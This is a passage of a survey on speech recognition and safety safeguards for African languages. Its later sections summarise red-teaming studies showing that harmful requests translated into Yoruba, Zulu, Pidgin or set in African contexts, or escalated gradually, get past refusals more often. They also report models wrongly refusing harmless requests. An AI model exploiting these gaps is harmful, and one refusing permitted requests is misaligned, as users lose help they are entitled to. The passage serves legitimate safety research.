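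*AfriVox-v2* attributes Sahara-v2's lead to regional training data. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, using recordings of people describing pictures in 19 African languages. The largest Omnilingual model had an average word error rate of 52.3%. An Omnilingual model about a fifth of that size reached 31.5% after fine-tuning on each language separately.

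For seven of the languages, Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the other 18 and tested it on the one they had left out. The error rate rose every time, by 6 to 47 points. This suggests that data from neighbouring languages can't replace recordings of the language itself, so a developer can't assume that a model trained on "African languages" will work in one that its training left out.

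Speaking style also affects error rates, but not always in the same direction. *WaxalNet* reports results for the largest Omnilingual model on read and spontaneous speech in six languages. The error rate was higher for spontaneous speech in Lingala (35%, compared with 12% for read speech), Amharic, Shona and Fula, but lower in Luganda and Oromo. In *AfriVox-v2*, all three systems in the first table did worse on unscripted Yoruba than on an older test of mostly read Yoruba, but did better on unscripted Swahili.

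Awobade and colleagues suspect that the low Swahili and Kinyarwanda figures reflect an overlap between training and test data. A recogniser tends to do better on recordings it was trained on, and even new recordings from the same collection may be easier because the topics and recording conditions are similar. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), the paper describing Meta's models, lists African Next Voices, a large project to record African languages, among its sources. Much of the speech in *AfriVox-v2* comes from the same project.

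The overlap with *PazaBench* is wider, since all six of its collections come from projects that Meta's paper also names. This doesn't prove that Meta trained on the test recordings, because most collections set some recordings aside for testing. The risk that it did is greatest for NaijaVoices, which covers Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. NaijaVoices had no official test portion when DeRenzi and colleagues used it, and Muchai and colleagues drew their own 3% sample, which may well include recordings used to train Omnilingual.

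Such overlaps can arise by accident. Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026), in *NUFO*, combined three public collections into a 174-hour benchmark for Ewe. They used digital fingerprints of the recordings to check for duplicates and found 699 recordings in both the training and test portions. The cleaned test portion has only 1,443 recordings, so that many duplicates could have made a model look much better than it was.

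After the cleaning, the best model had a word error rate of 38.0%. Scoring the same transcripts without counting punctuation and accents lowered the rate to 31.0%. Adding Bible readings and recordings of a related language variety more than tripled the number of training recordings but lowered the error rate by less than two percentage points. This is further evidence that the kind of speech matters as well as the number of hours.

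A language's script affects weak recognisers more than good ones. Amharic and Tigrinya use the Ge'ez script, in which each character usually stands for a consonant and a vowel together. A recogniser trained only on English can't write any of these characters, although it may get some letters right in Zulu by accident. This probably contributes to the poor Afroasiatic results in *PazaBench*. Suitable training can remove the disadvantage. In *AfriSwitch*, Sahara V2.5 transcribed Amharic better than any other language tested.

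DeRenzi and colleagues advise against comparing word error rates between languages, because a word can carry much more meaning in one language than in another. The Swahili word *tunafanya* means "we are doing", and one wrong sound makes the whole word an error. Yoruba tends to use several short words instead. This difference should raise the Swahili error rate relative to the Yoruba one, so it can't explain why Yoruba's is higher. Tone, dialects and differences in training data are more likely reasons, but no test has separated their effects.

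### From word errors to lost requests

A safeguard rarely needs every word of a request. It may need only three, such as the action, the object and the person affected. Suppose that a recogniser mishears each word with probability w, and that an error in one word makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Each critical word then survives with probability 1 − w. The chance that all k critical words survive is:

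P = (1 − w)^k

| Chance of mishearing each word | 1 critical word | 3 critical words | 5 critical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, a good result in English | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 7%, as in unscripted Swahili | 93% | 80% | 70% |
| 24%, Sahara-v2's average | 76% | 44% | 25% |
| 34%, an Omnilingual median | 66% | 29% | 13% |

The chance of getting at least one critical word wrong grows quickly with the number of critical words. At an error rate of 24%, a recogniser gets about three words in four right, but if a message has three critical words, it gets all of them right less than half of the time. To get all three right 90% of the time, it would need an error rate of about 3.5%.

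These numbers are only illustrative, mainly because errors cluster. Background noise or an unfamiliar word can spoil several words together. In one *AfriSwitch* recording, a Swahili speaker talks about plastering a building. An Omnilingual model left out the English phrase "plaster work" all three times the speaker used it, but otherwise wrote fluent Swahili. The model's word error rate for Swahili in that test was 39%, so if errors were independent, it would miss three given words only about 6% of the time (0.39³).

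The share of requests in which all three critical words are correct can be higher or lower than the 44% the formula predicts, depending on how errors cluster. A recogniser that mishears 24% of critical words would get all three right in 76% of requests if its errors always affected all three words together. It would do so in only 28% of requests if it never misheard more than one of the three in the same request.

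Word error rate also counts insertions, which don't remove any of the speaker's words. When Olufemi and colleagues asked native speakers to check transcripts, they found recognisers stuck in loops, including one that repeated a word more than 100 times. If a recogniser transcribed 1,000 recordings of 20 words each and added 100 extra words to each of ten transcripts, the loops alone would add five percentage points to the word error rate, even if every spoken word were correct. An estimate of lost words based on word error rate would therefore be too high.

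Inserted words can themselves be harmful. *AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark, found that some recognisers filled silences with unrelated words. Some general-purpose models summarised the speech or added a plausible answer to a question that nobody had asked. A safeguard that reads such a transcript may judge something the user never said.

### Numbers and names

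The formula also assumes that critical words are no harder to recognise than others, which is doubtful for numbers and names. *AfriVox-v2* reports that Sahara-v2 had a word error rate of 16.1% on general speech, 20.3% on sentences containing numbers and 23.1% on sentences containing names. Gemini and the largest Omnilingual model did slightly better on sentences with numbers or names than on general speech. Word error rate covers every word in a sentence, so these results don't show how often the number or name itself was wrong.

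*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) tested models on English spoken with African accents, and most had word error rates above 40% on African names, numbers and spoken financial commands. Keli and colleagues found that models also made errors on names and loanwords in Ewe. One model shortened *Solomo* (Solomon) to *Solo*. Whisper sometimes replaced a name with a similar-sounding Ewe word, so no odd spelling reveals the error.

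Mistakes like these can do harm even when nobody has bad intentions. A shopkeeper might ask a banking assistant, in Yoruba, to pay a supplier 40,000 naira. The Yoruba for "forty" is *ogójì*, and "one hundred and forty" is *ogóje*. The two words differ only in the last vowel and its tone. If the recogniser transcribes the first as the second, the assistant overpays the supplier by 100,000 naira. One wrong word in a ten-word request is a word error rate of 10%, well below the Yoruba averages above. If the recogniser gets the amount right but the supplier's name wrong, the money may go to a stranger.

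Training the model to refuse harmful requests wouldn't prevent either mistake, and a request to pay a supplier 140,000 naira wouldn't normally trigger a content filter. The assistant could instead read the amount and the name aloud and wait for the shopkeeper to confirm them. Unlike an on-screen transcript, this also works for people who can't read.

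## Languages without a settled spelling

Word error rate is calculated as if there were one correct way to write what the speaker said, which is nearly true of English but not of Bambara. A careful Bambara writer may use *b'a* or *bɛ a* for the same words, *è* or *ɛ* for the same vowel, and one long word or two shorter ones for "sovereignty". Most speakers never write any of these, because schools in Mali teach in French.

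In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025) sort primarily spoken languages by literacy. Yoruba, Igbo and Swahili have literature for adults and many readers. Bambara and Wolof have a fairly stable official spelling, but few people read them fluently and only a handful write them well. Most other African languages with a writing system have almost no texts and no standard spelling.

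The lack of a settled spelling makes transcription slow. Ten Bambara transcribers correcting a speech recogniser's drafts at home needed about 36 hours of work for each hour of speech, compared with the usual three to six for English. All nine who answered a survey had degrees, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years. Better drafts later reduced the work to about 17 hours, according to Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP*. Even at that rate, transcribing 300 hours of speech would take about 5,100 hours of work.

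### The Bambara benchmark

In February 2026, Diallo, Diarra and colleagues (2026), in *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?*, published a test of 37 recognisers on one hour of Bambara. One man reads an official translation of Mali's constitution in a studio, and the correct transcripts use the standard spelling. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Recogniser | Word error | Character error |
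|---|---|---|
| Soloba v3 (RobotsMali), lowest word error | 46.8 | 16.0 |
| Djelia v1, lowest character error | 48.6 | 13.0 |
| Soloni v3 (RobotsMali) | 48.3 | 14.8 |
| MMS (Meta) | 61.1 | 14.7 |
| Omnilingual, largest (Meta) | 62.6 | 15.1 |
| Median of all 37 | 63.3 | 21.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 121.1 | 75.1 |

Whisper had no Bambara in its training data, and some versions produced text in Arabic script. The eight best models tested by Diallo and colleagues all come from RobotsMali and Djelia, where several of the paper's authors work. The models' lead is still plausible, because both groups train models specifically for Bambara. Diallo and colleagues conclude that no system is ready for a voice assistant, which they say needs a word error rate below 15%.

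Their scoring ignores capitals and punctuation but counts almost every other difference as a mistake. In one five-word heading, the MMS recogniser wrote *yɛrɛma hɔrɔnya* for *yɛrɛmahɔrɔnya* ("sovereignty"). The extra space counts as one substituted word and one inserted word, so the word error rate is 40%, although the character error rate is only 2.8%. This may partly explain why MMS and Soloni v3 get about the same share of characters wrong but differ by 13 points in word error rate.

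However, the gap between character and word error rates doesn't prove that spelling is the main problem. If a recogniser got 13% of letters wrong at random, about half of all five-letter words would contain at least one wrong letter (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). That is close to Djelia v1's word error rate, even though the calculation assumes no spelling variants.

Diallo and colleagues deliberately left out code-switching, though they say Bambara speakers often mix in French, even in formal settings. French words would add more spelling variants, because Bambara writers sometimes keep the French spelling and sometimes adapt it. The constitution also differs from the speech used to train some of the models. Soloni v3 did better on noisy radio speech, with a word error rate of 37.1%, because its training included similar broadcasts.

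### How many errors are only spelling

Research on Indian languages gives some idea of how much spelling matters. Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, ran a recogniser on recordings in 22 languages and asked experienced transcribers to correct its output. The word error rate between the corrected transcripts and the original human ones was 20.4%. Spelling doesn't account for all of this difference, because some of the speech was unclear and transcribers who start from a draft may overlook mistakes in it.

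Bhogale and colleagues then listed acceptable spellings for each word. A language model generated variants, native speakers corrected the list, and any listed spelling counted as correct. This lowered the best recogniser's word error rate by 6.3 points on average. In Malayalam, which often joins words, the rate fell from 30.1% to 16.0%. *Vimarsha* (2026), a later benchmark for Indian languages, takes its variants from the outputs of several recognisers instead.

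Nobody has made such a list for the Bambara benchmark. Even if a list halved the best word error rate, as one nearly did in Malayalam, about 23% would remain. Spelling variation probably makes Bambara recognisers look worse than they are, but it probably doesn't explain all their errors.

Inconsistent transcripts also make a recogniser harder to train. In *Kunnafonidilaw ka Cadeau*, Diarra, Kamaté and colleagues (2025) trained models on 33 hours of Malian radio. Word error rates rarely fell below 70% until they standardised the numbers, the marking of French words and the labels for noises such as laughter. The best model then reached the 37.1% mentioned above. Part of that improvement comes from easier scoring, since they applied the same simplifications to the test transcripts and also removed accents, including any that marked tone.

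Word error rate can even rank two recognisers in the wrong order. In a RobotsMali comparison, native speakers preferred a model trained on everyday radio speech to one trained on cleaner recordings, despite its higher word error rate (39.4% against 36.1%). They found it better with names, code-switching and overlapping voices. The test had only 45 clips totalling three minutes, so it supports little more than asking listeners as well as counting errors.

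### What a text filter has to learn from

A text filter is trained on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. For Wolof, *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) lists a collection of 3,510 tweets, which mix Wolof with other languages, as the first open collection of its kind. Spelling variation means that such a small collection has even fewer examples of each written form. If an insult appears in twelve tweets and in three spellings, the filter has about four examples of each spelling, and a speech recogniser may produce a fourth spelling that isn't in the examples. A filter built on a large language model may also have been trained on Wolof from other text, but the spelling there is inconsistent too.

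*CamSpokenNLI* (Ebika, 2026) shows how little a small classifier can learn from very few examples of Cameroon Pidgin, a mainly spoken language. Given a sentence such as "light no de molyko fo two days na so" (the power has been off in Molyko for two days), the classifier had to decide whether a second sentence followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. After training on about 91 such pairs, it was right 44.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It did not do significantly better than a version given only the second sentence.

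The classifier worked from correct transcripts, which a voice assistant wouldn't have. Whisper's best word error rate on the same recordings was 66.6%. When its largest version had to identify the language on its own, it labelled 93 of the 114 recordings as Yoruba or Swahili. All the recordings are of Ebika's own voice, so other speakers could get better or worse results.

### Translating speech directly into English

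A system can avoid the spelling problem by translating speech into English without first transcribing it. An English filter, which has far more examples to learn from, could then check the translation. The translation system's training data consist of recordings paired with English sentences, so the people who prepare them have to understand the language but don't have to write it.

For *MGhana-ST* (Acquaye, Johnson et al., 2026), 37 native speakers listened to clips in four languages of Ghana and wrote down the meaning in English. The experiments used 16 hours of this material. The researchers scored the models by BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Models trained on a single language scored 15.5 in Ewe, 18.8 in Twi, 35.3 in Ga and 47.6 in Fante.

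Fante has the highest score but the least training data, at 1.6 hours. Its clips last 1.3 seconds on average and come from a list of about 130 prompts, so a model can do well by recognising phrases it has heard before. The Ewe clips are longer and rarely repeat, so the Ewe score of 15.5 is a better guide to how such a model would handle a new request. Training one model on all four languages lowered the Ewe score to 8.5 and didn't clearly help any of the others.

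Acquaye and colleagues did not compare direct translation with a pipeline, because they knew of no recogniser with acceptable accuracy in these languages. Maltais, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaS2ST*, did make the comparison for Nigerian languages. Three bilingual judges per language rated spoken English translations of 100 sentences from 0 to 100:

| Method | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
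| Gemini 3.1, translating from the sound | 99.2 | 72.8 | 93.2 |
| Omnilingual recogniser, then a text translator | 75.0 | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| SeamlessM4T, translating from the sound | 4.1 | 29.0 | 59.3 |

Gemini's lead is large, but leaving out the transcript may not be the cause, since Gemini is also much more capable than the other models. SeamlessM4T left out the transcript too and had the worst ratings, even though Maltais and colleagues had trained it further on their own recordings. It had no built-in support for Hausa. The sentences were also read aloud from written news. Gemini has probably had much more Yoruba to learn from than Ga or Bambara.

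Neither study ran a safety filter on the translations. A filter would probably have trouble with translations that are wrong but fluent. A misspelled Bambara word may look odd, but nothing in the English sentence "I want to sell my husband" shows that the speaker said "vehicle". A translator may also turn a local insult or a veiled threat into harmless English. *Breaking the Barriers of Text-Hungry and Audio-Deficient AI* (2025) argues for translating sound directly into sound, without text. That would suit unwritten languages but leave a text filter with nothing to check.

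### Listening for keywords

A moderator who only needs to find certain words can search for their sound. The system in Jacobs, Rakotonirina and colleagues (2023), in *Towards hate speech detection in low-resource languages*, uses a neural network that turns a stretch of speech of any length into a list of 100 numbers, called an acoustic word embedding. Training brings the lists for two recordings of the same word close together. To search for a keyword, the system averages the lists for ten recorded examples. It then slides a window along the broadcast and compares each stretch with the average:

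similarity = (q · z) / (‖q‖ ‖z‖)

Here q is the list for the keyword and z is the list for the stretch of speech. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, and the system flags the stretches with the highest results.

The network learned from pairs of words in Abkhazian, Basque, Czech, Swedish and Tamil, and needed only about a minute of recorded keywords in the language being searched. Jacobs and colleagues compared it with recognisers trained on five minutes, one hour and 30 hours of transcribed speech. On read Swahili and Wolof, even the five-minute recogniser had a better balance of correct and missed detections than the network.

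The radio test covered only Swahili and used 14 words that local experts considered inflammatory, including the words for "cockroaches", "machete" and "tribe". A native speaker checked 100 clips flagged by each system. Of the clips from the embedding system, 45% contained a keyword, compared with 36%, 42% and 52% for the three recognisers. Music seems to have caused errors in the recognisers, since 30% of the clips from the best one contained music, compared with only 2% of those from the embedding system.

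With 100 clips each, the difference between 45% and 42% could be due to chance. The comparison also favoured the embedding system, which supplied its 100 most confident matches, while the recognisers' clips were a random sample of their detections. Because nobody transcribed the broadcasts, the test can't show how many keywords each system missed.

A newer method does considerably better. *Low-resource keyword spotting using contrastively trained transformer acoustic word embeddings* (Herreilers, Jacobs and Niesler, 2025) also trains the network to push different words apart, and tests it on radio in Luganda and Bambara with no transcribed speech in either. If a Bambara keyword occurred in 100 clips, the system's top 100 would contain about 68 of them. The figure for Luganda was 63. On the development recordings, the older type of network found 61 and 48, and the new one 73 and 69. However,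 the Bambara system had two hours of recorded keywords, and the results cover only words fairly common on the radio.

The list would therefore still omit about a third of the occurrences. Speakers can also avoid the keywords, and in a tonal language such as Bambara a keyword may sound much like a harmless word with different tones. Neither paper measures how often that happens.

Even a correct match is weak evidence of intent. Jacobs and colleagues point out that "do not kill your neighbour" contains the word "kill", and they would send flagged clips to human moderators. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of labelled hate speech in 15 African languages, reports that keyword filters applied without context have led to censorship in parts of the Global South. Keyword spotting is thus better suited to choosing which broadcasts a person should review than to deciding whether an assistant should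 answer.

### Recognising whole phrases

If an assistant has only a few functions, it can treat each command as a single sound pattern without converting it to text. *Using Radio Archives for Low-Resource Speech Recognition* (Doumbouya, Einstein and Piech, 2021) describes a recogniser built for such an assistant in Maninka, Pular and Susu, three languages of Guinea and its neighbours. The assistant was meant to let people who can't read manage their phone contacts.

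The researchers trained an encoder on 142 hours of untranscribed radio. They also recorded 10,083 clips of 49 people saying commands such as "add a person" and "delete that", the ten digits and some common names. A small network learned to sort the encoder's output into 105 classes. Each name had one class, and every other phrase had a separate class for each language, including French. The network chose the right class 88.0% of the time. An existing encoder trained on 960 hours of English did about as well (88.8%), so training on the radio archive did not improve accuracy here, although it did help a separate network tell the three languages apart.

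At 88% accuracy, the assistant would get all nine digits of a dictated phone number right only about 32% of the time if errors were independent (0.88⁹). The real figure should be higher, because the assistant can rule out every class that isn't a digit at that point. It also asks the user to confirm before it saves a contact.

The short list of commands is a safeguard, since an assistant that only manages contacts cannot give weapon instructions. But the network has no class for speech outside its 105 phrases, so it would classify a cry for help as one of them.

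A developer could train a similar network to recognise threats, much as some companies sell audio classifiers for moderating voice chat. This would be harder than recognising a command such as "delete that", because threats can be worded in far more ways. The network would need recordings of many different threats and of harmless speech that resembles them, and native speakers to label both. Doumbouya, Einstein and Piech warn in Scientific American's *Why AI Needs to Be Able to Understand All the World's Languages* that people who come online with languages like these will lack the automated moderation that speakers of major languages have. Their own recordings contain only commands, digits and names, so a network could not learn moderation from them.

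## How well models refuse typed requests in African languages

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 refused harmful requests less often when they were translated into languages such as Zulu. The problem also affects speech interfaces, because even if a recogniser transcribed a harmful Yoruba request perfectly, the language model might be less likely to refuse it than the same request in English.

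Translating a harmful request is now seldom enough to get a model to comply. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent 47 harmful requests to commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek's model complied with more than 10% in any language, and its highest rate was 17.4%, in Zulu. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but with so few requests the differences could be due to chance. Models complied much more often in longer conversations that approached the harmful request gradually, including in English. Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, found that compliance was 8% or less when requests were plainly translated into Shanghainese, Cantonese or classical Chinese.

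### Results by model

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba, with 986 requests in each language except Xhosa, which has 643. The researchers took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public English test, and native speakers corrected machine translations of them. For a second set, they moved the 100 harmful requests to African settings before translating them, so that a request about exam fraud, for instance, mentions Uganda's national exams. Data collectors in Nigeria wrote another 343 harmful requests about local situations, most of them involving physical harm or fraud. The last set, which Xhosa lacks, mixes English into the translations of those 343 requests.

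The models also received each request in English. Comparing a request with its translation shows the effect of language, and comparing Western and African settings in English shows the effect of setting.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, sorted the answers into compliance, refusal and deflection. It agreed with native speakers on only about 65% of a sample, so small differences mean little. These are some of the results for harmful requests, in percent, without Xhosa and the mixed-language set:

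| Model | Jailbreak success, English | Jailbreak success, African languages | Deflection, English | Deflection, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Grok-4 | 23.1 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 11.4 | 18.5 | 5.6 | 20.4 |
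| Average of 16 models | 15.8 | 17.2 | 6.1 | 20.1 |

Jailbreaks succeeded more often in the African languages for ten of the 16 models and less often for the other six. The success rate more than doubled for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and fell slightly for the larger Claude Opus 4.8.

Refusals changed more consistently. On average, the models refused 78.1% of the harmful requests in English and 62.7% in the African languages, and deflections made up nearly all of the difference. Grok-4 was an exception, refusing more often in the African languages (78.7%) than in English (72.1%), so poor understanding alone doesn't explain its lower jailbreak success. However, its results may be incomplete because its developer withdrew it during the study.

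Several things could weaken a model's refusals in a language such as Yoruba. Its safety training may have included few Yoruba requests. The model may process Yoruba too poorly to detect the harm in a request. It may also interpret every word correctly but miss that a Nigerian reference makes the request harmful.

### Western and African settings

The English versions help to isolate the effect of local references, because the models have no trouble with the language. Akinode and colleagues give detailed results for nine models, which have these averages across the models and the same six African languages, in percent:

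| Harmful requests | Jailbreak success, English | Jailbreak success, African languages | Deflection, English | Deflection, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western setting | 5.8 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| Adapted to an African setting | 17.0 | 20.5 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| Written in Nigeria | 22.5 | 20.0 | 7.7 | 22.9 |

Translating the Western requests nearly tripled the jailbreak success rate, from 5.8% to 15.3%. Moving them to an African setting but leaving them in English raised it slightly more, to 17.0%. In English, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 complied with 2% of the Western requests, 11% of the adapted ones and 20% of those written in Nigeria.

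Translating the requests written in Nigeria into African languages didn't raise jailbreak success. But the models deflected three times as many of them as before translation, so they may have complied less partly because they understood less.

The setting may matter because models learn to recognise harm partly from familiar details. A scam that imitates an American bank probably resembles many examples in a model's safety training, but one that works through a Nigerian church may not. A developer who only translated an English safety test into Yoruba would miss this weakness.

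However, the sets also differ in other ways. The adapted requests usually contain more detail than the originals. JailbreakBench has been public since 2024, so developers may have trained their models to refuse its requests or similar ones. Akinode and colleagues also discarded any request written in Nigeria that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which probably made that set harder for other models to refuse. This filtering can't explain the result for the adapted requests, because the researchers didn't apply it to them.

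Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, found that models complied with some kinds of harmful requests much more often than others. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests for Nigeria and sent them to six older models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. In Pidgin, the models complied with 27% of requests for dangerous or illegal instructions and 44% of requests for stereotypes or discrimination. Recognising an ethnic stereotype can take local knowledge, which fits the explanation about unfamiliar references. But developers may also have trained these models to be less strict about stereotypes than about dangerous instructions.

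### How much the model understands

Native speakers scored 120 answers from each model in each language. They recorded whether the model refused, whether its answer was harmful and whether it seemed to have understood the request. These are the results for three of the models, in percent:

| Model | Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69 | 13 | 98 |
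| | Yoruba | 55 | 6 | 92 |
| | Pidgin | 67 | 12 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | English | 47 | 18 | 50 |
| | Yoruba | 1 | 41 | 72 |
| | Pidgin | 37 | 23 | 55 |
| Qwen3 32B | English | 34 | 13 | 99 |
| | Yoruba | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| | Pidgin | 27 | 28 | 87 |

Qwen3 gave harmful answers to only 1% of the Yoruba requests, mainly because it understood only 8% of them. It refused only 1%.

The Pidgin results are more worrying. Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, and Qwen3 understood 87% of the requests, yet it gave harmful answers more than twice as often as in English. Poor understanding can't easily explain this, and a more likely reason is that Qwen3's safety training contained too little Pidgin for it to learn when to refuse requests in a language it could already answer in.

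GPT-4o mini refused almost none of the Yoruba requests and gave harmful answers to 41% of them, so it must have understood many of them. Its score for understanding is hard to interpret, though, because it is lower in English (50%) than in Yoruba (72%). The native speakers had to judge understanding from the answers, and a brief refusal gives little evidence of it, so they may have scored many of the model's English refusals as failures to understand. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly everything and gave harmful answers no more often in Yoruba or Pidgin than in English, so even older models are not always less safe in these languages.

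*TukaBench* also suggests that models are safer in languages with more written text. Swahili has the most of the African languages it tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 2% of the Western requests in English, 11% in Swahili, 34% in Igbo and 58% in Yoruba. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.2, which complied with 0% in Swahili and 8% in Yoruba. Akinode and colleagues used a different translation model for Yoruba because Google Translate doesn't reliably keep accent marks. Many speech recognisers don't reliably keep them either, so transcripts of real speech would often be less clear than these requests.

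Models deflected requests unusually often in Amharic. GPT-5.2 deflected 31% of the Amharic versions of requests written in Nigeria, but no more than 10% of the versions in any other African language. A suspected cause is Amharic's Ge'ez script, which language models split into many more pieces than Latin script.

Grok-3 deflected 50% of the Amharic requests in that set, while the newer Grok-4.3 deflected 27%. Refusals made up most of the difference, rising from 37% to 54%, but jailbreak success also rose, from 13% to 18%.

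Mixing English into a request also helps models understand it. Deflections fell for 10 of the 12 models with complete results, but jailbreak success changed by less than four percentage points for 11 of the 12. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose average jailbreak success rose from about 3% to 27% as its deflections fell from 60% to 9%. Its low jailbreak success in the other sets may therefore result more from deflection than from good safety training. The test settings could also explain part of such a large change, especially since Gemini 2.5 Pro's deflections rose by 24 points.

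Poor understanding also affects people with harmless requests. Eight models answered 40% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests in English, refused 48%, and deflected 13% with answers that missed the point. In the African languages, they answered about a third, refused 40% and deflected 28%. The refusal rates are high in both cases because these requests were written to resemble harmful ones.

### Filters

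Input and output filters also have to work in the user's language. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested this in ten African languages in *UbuntuGuard*. They started with questions from 155 health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 turned each question into a list of rules for an assistant, such as how to respond to a false belief about smoking. Other models then wrote one conversation in which the assistant follows the rules and another in which it breaks at least one. The filter has to identify which conversations break the rules.

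OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a filter that can apply rules supplied by a developer, had an F1 score of 97% when both the rules and the conversation were in English. Its score fell to 85% when only the conversation was in an African language, and to 78% when both were. Eleven of the 15 models tested did better with English rules than with translated ones, so developers may get more accurate results by keeping the rules in English. Part of that advantage may come from bad translations, although those that scored poorly in an automatic check were removed. The F1 score of NeMoGuard, a filter with fixed rules, fell from 37% for English conversations to below 2% for African-language ones.

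General-purpose models often did better than specialised filters. DeepSeek-3.1 had the best F1 score, 81%, when everything was in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues point out that none of the 15 models had been trained on African-language conversations paired with rules.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides data that developers can use for such training. It covers ten African languages, with about 2,000 requests in each. Grok 3 generated situations specific to each country, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each situation. One situation involves fake charities for refugees in the Congolese city of Goma. A harmless request is for instructions on registering a charity, and a harmful one is for help with fraud. Because both mention the same place and topic, a filter can't do well by flagging every mention of refugees or Goma. Native speakers labelled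 the requests and checked the translations.

Nearly half of the existing filters had an F1 of 53% or less at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in the African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the others more often flagged harmless ones. A filter that Azime and colleagues trained on their data performed about as well as some filters 30 times its size.

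### Training models to refuse in African languages

The same researchers also tested how language models respond to the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it handled the risk, which included refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. It gave no credit when an answer avoided harm only by being incoherent or irrelevant, which Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance".

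GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 for safety in the African languages and 98.8 in English. The gap was much wider for some models that anyone can download. Gemma 4 31B scored 68.5 in the African languages and 87.5 in English, and the older Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. Llama's answers in the African languages also scored only 8.4 for language quality, so its safety score there was probably low largely because it couldn't write a usable answer.

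Fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good answers raised two small models' safety scores in the African languages, from 50.5 to 73.9 for AfriqueQwen3.5 4B and from 50.3 to 68.7 for Tiny Aya Earth. This is some of the most direct evidence that a lack of suitable training data weakens safety in these languages. But the training also improved the models' writing, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from learning when to refuse and how much from learning the language. Grok 3 also wrote both the training and the test requests, so the gains might be smaller with requests from real users, although the test situations were new.

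The form of the training examples also affected the scores. In another version, the model had to state whether the request was safe and name the kind of harm before answering. This raised Tiny Aya Earth's score to 66.4 but lowered AfriqueQwen's to 38.5, well below its score before training.

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. Before this training, the model's refusal rate on 500 such requests was already 100%, but 96.2% of the responses counted as refusals were in poor Hausa, and many didn't engage with the request at all. Every trained version also scored 100%, so the refusal rate can't show whether the training made the model safer.

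Versions of the model did differ clearly in how they treated 200 harmless requests. After training on 3,000 examples that people had corrected, the model wrongly refused 40.5% of these requests, up from 9.6%. Adding 7,000 uncorrected machine translations lowered this to 24.5% and improved the Hausa in its refusals. A further stage of training, in which the model learned to prefer one of two answers, cut wrongful refusals to 11.0%, but its refusals were again almost all in poor Hausa. Even the best version scored only 0.26 out of 1 for helpfulness on ordinary requests, about the same as the untrained model.

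## What changes when the request is spoken

A model that refuses a typed request may comply when someone says the same thing aloud. Researchers have compared typed and spoken requests mainly in European languages and accented English. Many models refuse less reliably when the request is spoken, and less reliably in other languages than in English. The choice of model usually affects refusals more than speech or language does. Some of the largest reported effects come from distorted recordings.

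### Human voices in five languages

Most spoken safety tests use synthetic voices. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses recordings from 52 volunteers, all researchers. Its test, RedVox, covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Some of the requests concern crime, drugs, weapons, sexual content or self-harm, and the rest contain stereotypes. The volunteers said the harmful part aloud and typed a short question to accompany it. For example, a volunteer could say that rich people like to show off their wealth, and then type "Why is this?"

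RedVox also includes requests that the volunteers typed in full. It adds a few seconds of silence, background noise or babble to these requests to test whether the mere presence of audio changes the model's answer.

GPT-5.5 sorted the answers into four classes. An answer is safe if the model understood the request and discouraged it, and unsafe if the model endorsed it or helped with it. Controversial answers fall in between. An answer is "safe by accident" if it is harmless only because the model misunderstood, which is close to deflection. These are the results over all five languages, in percent:

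| Model | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 (OpenAI) | 1.1 | 3.2 | 9.9 |
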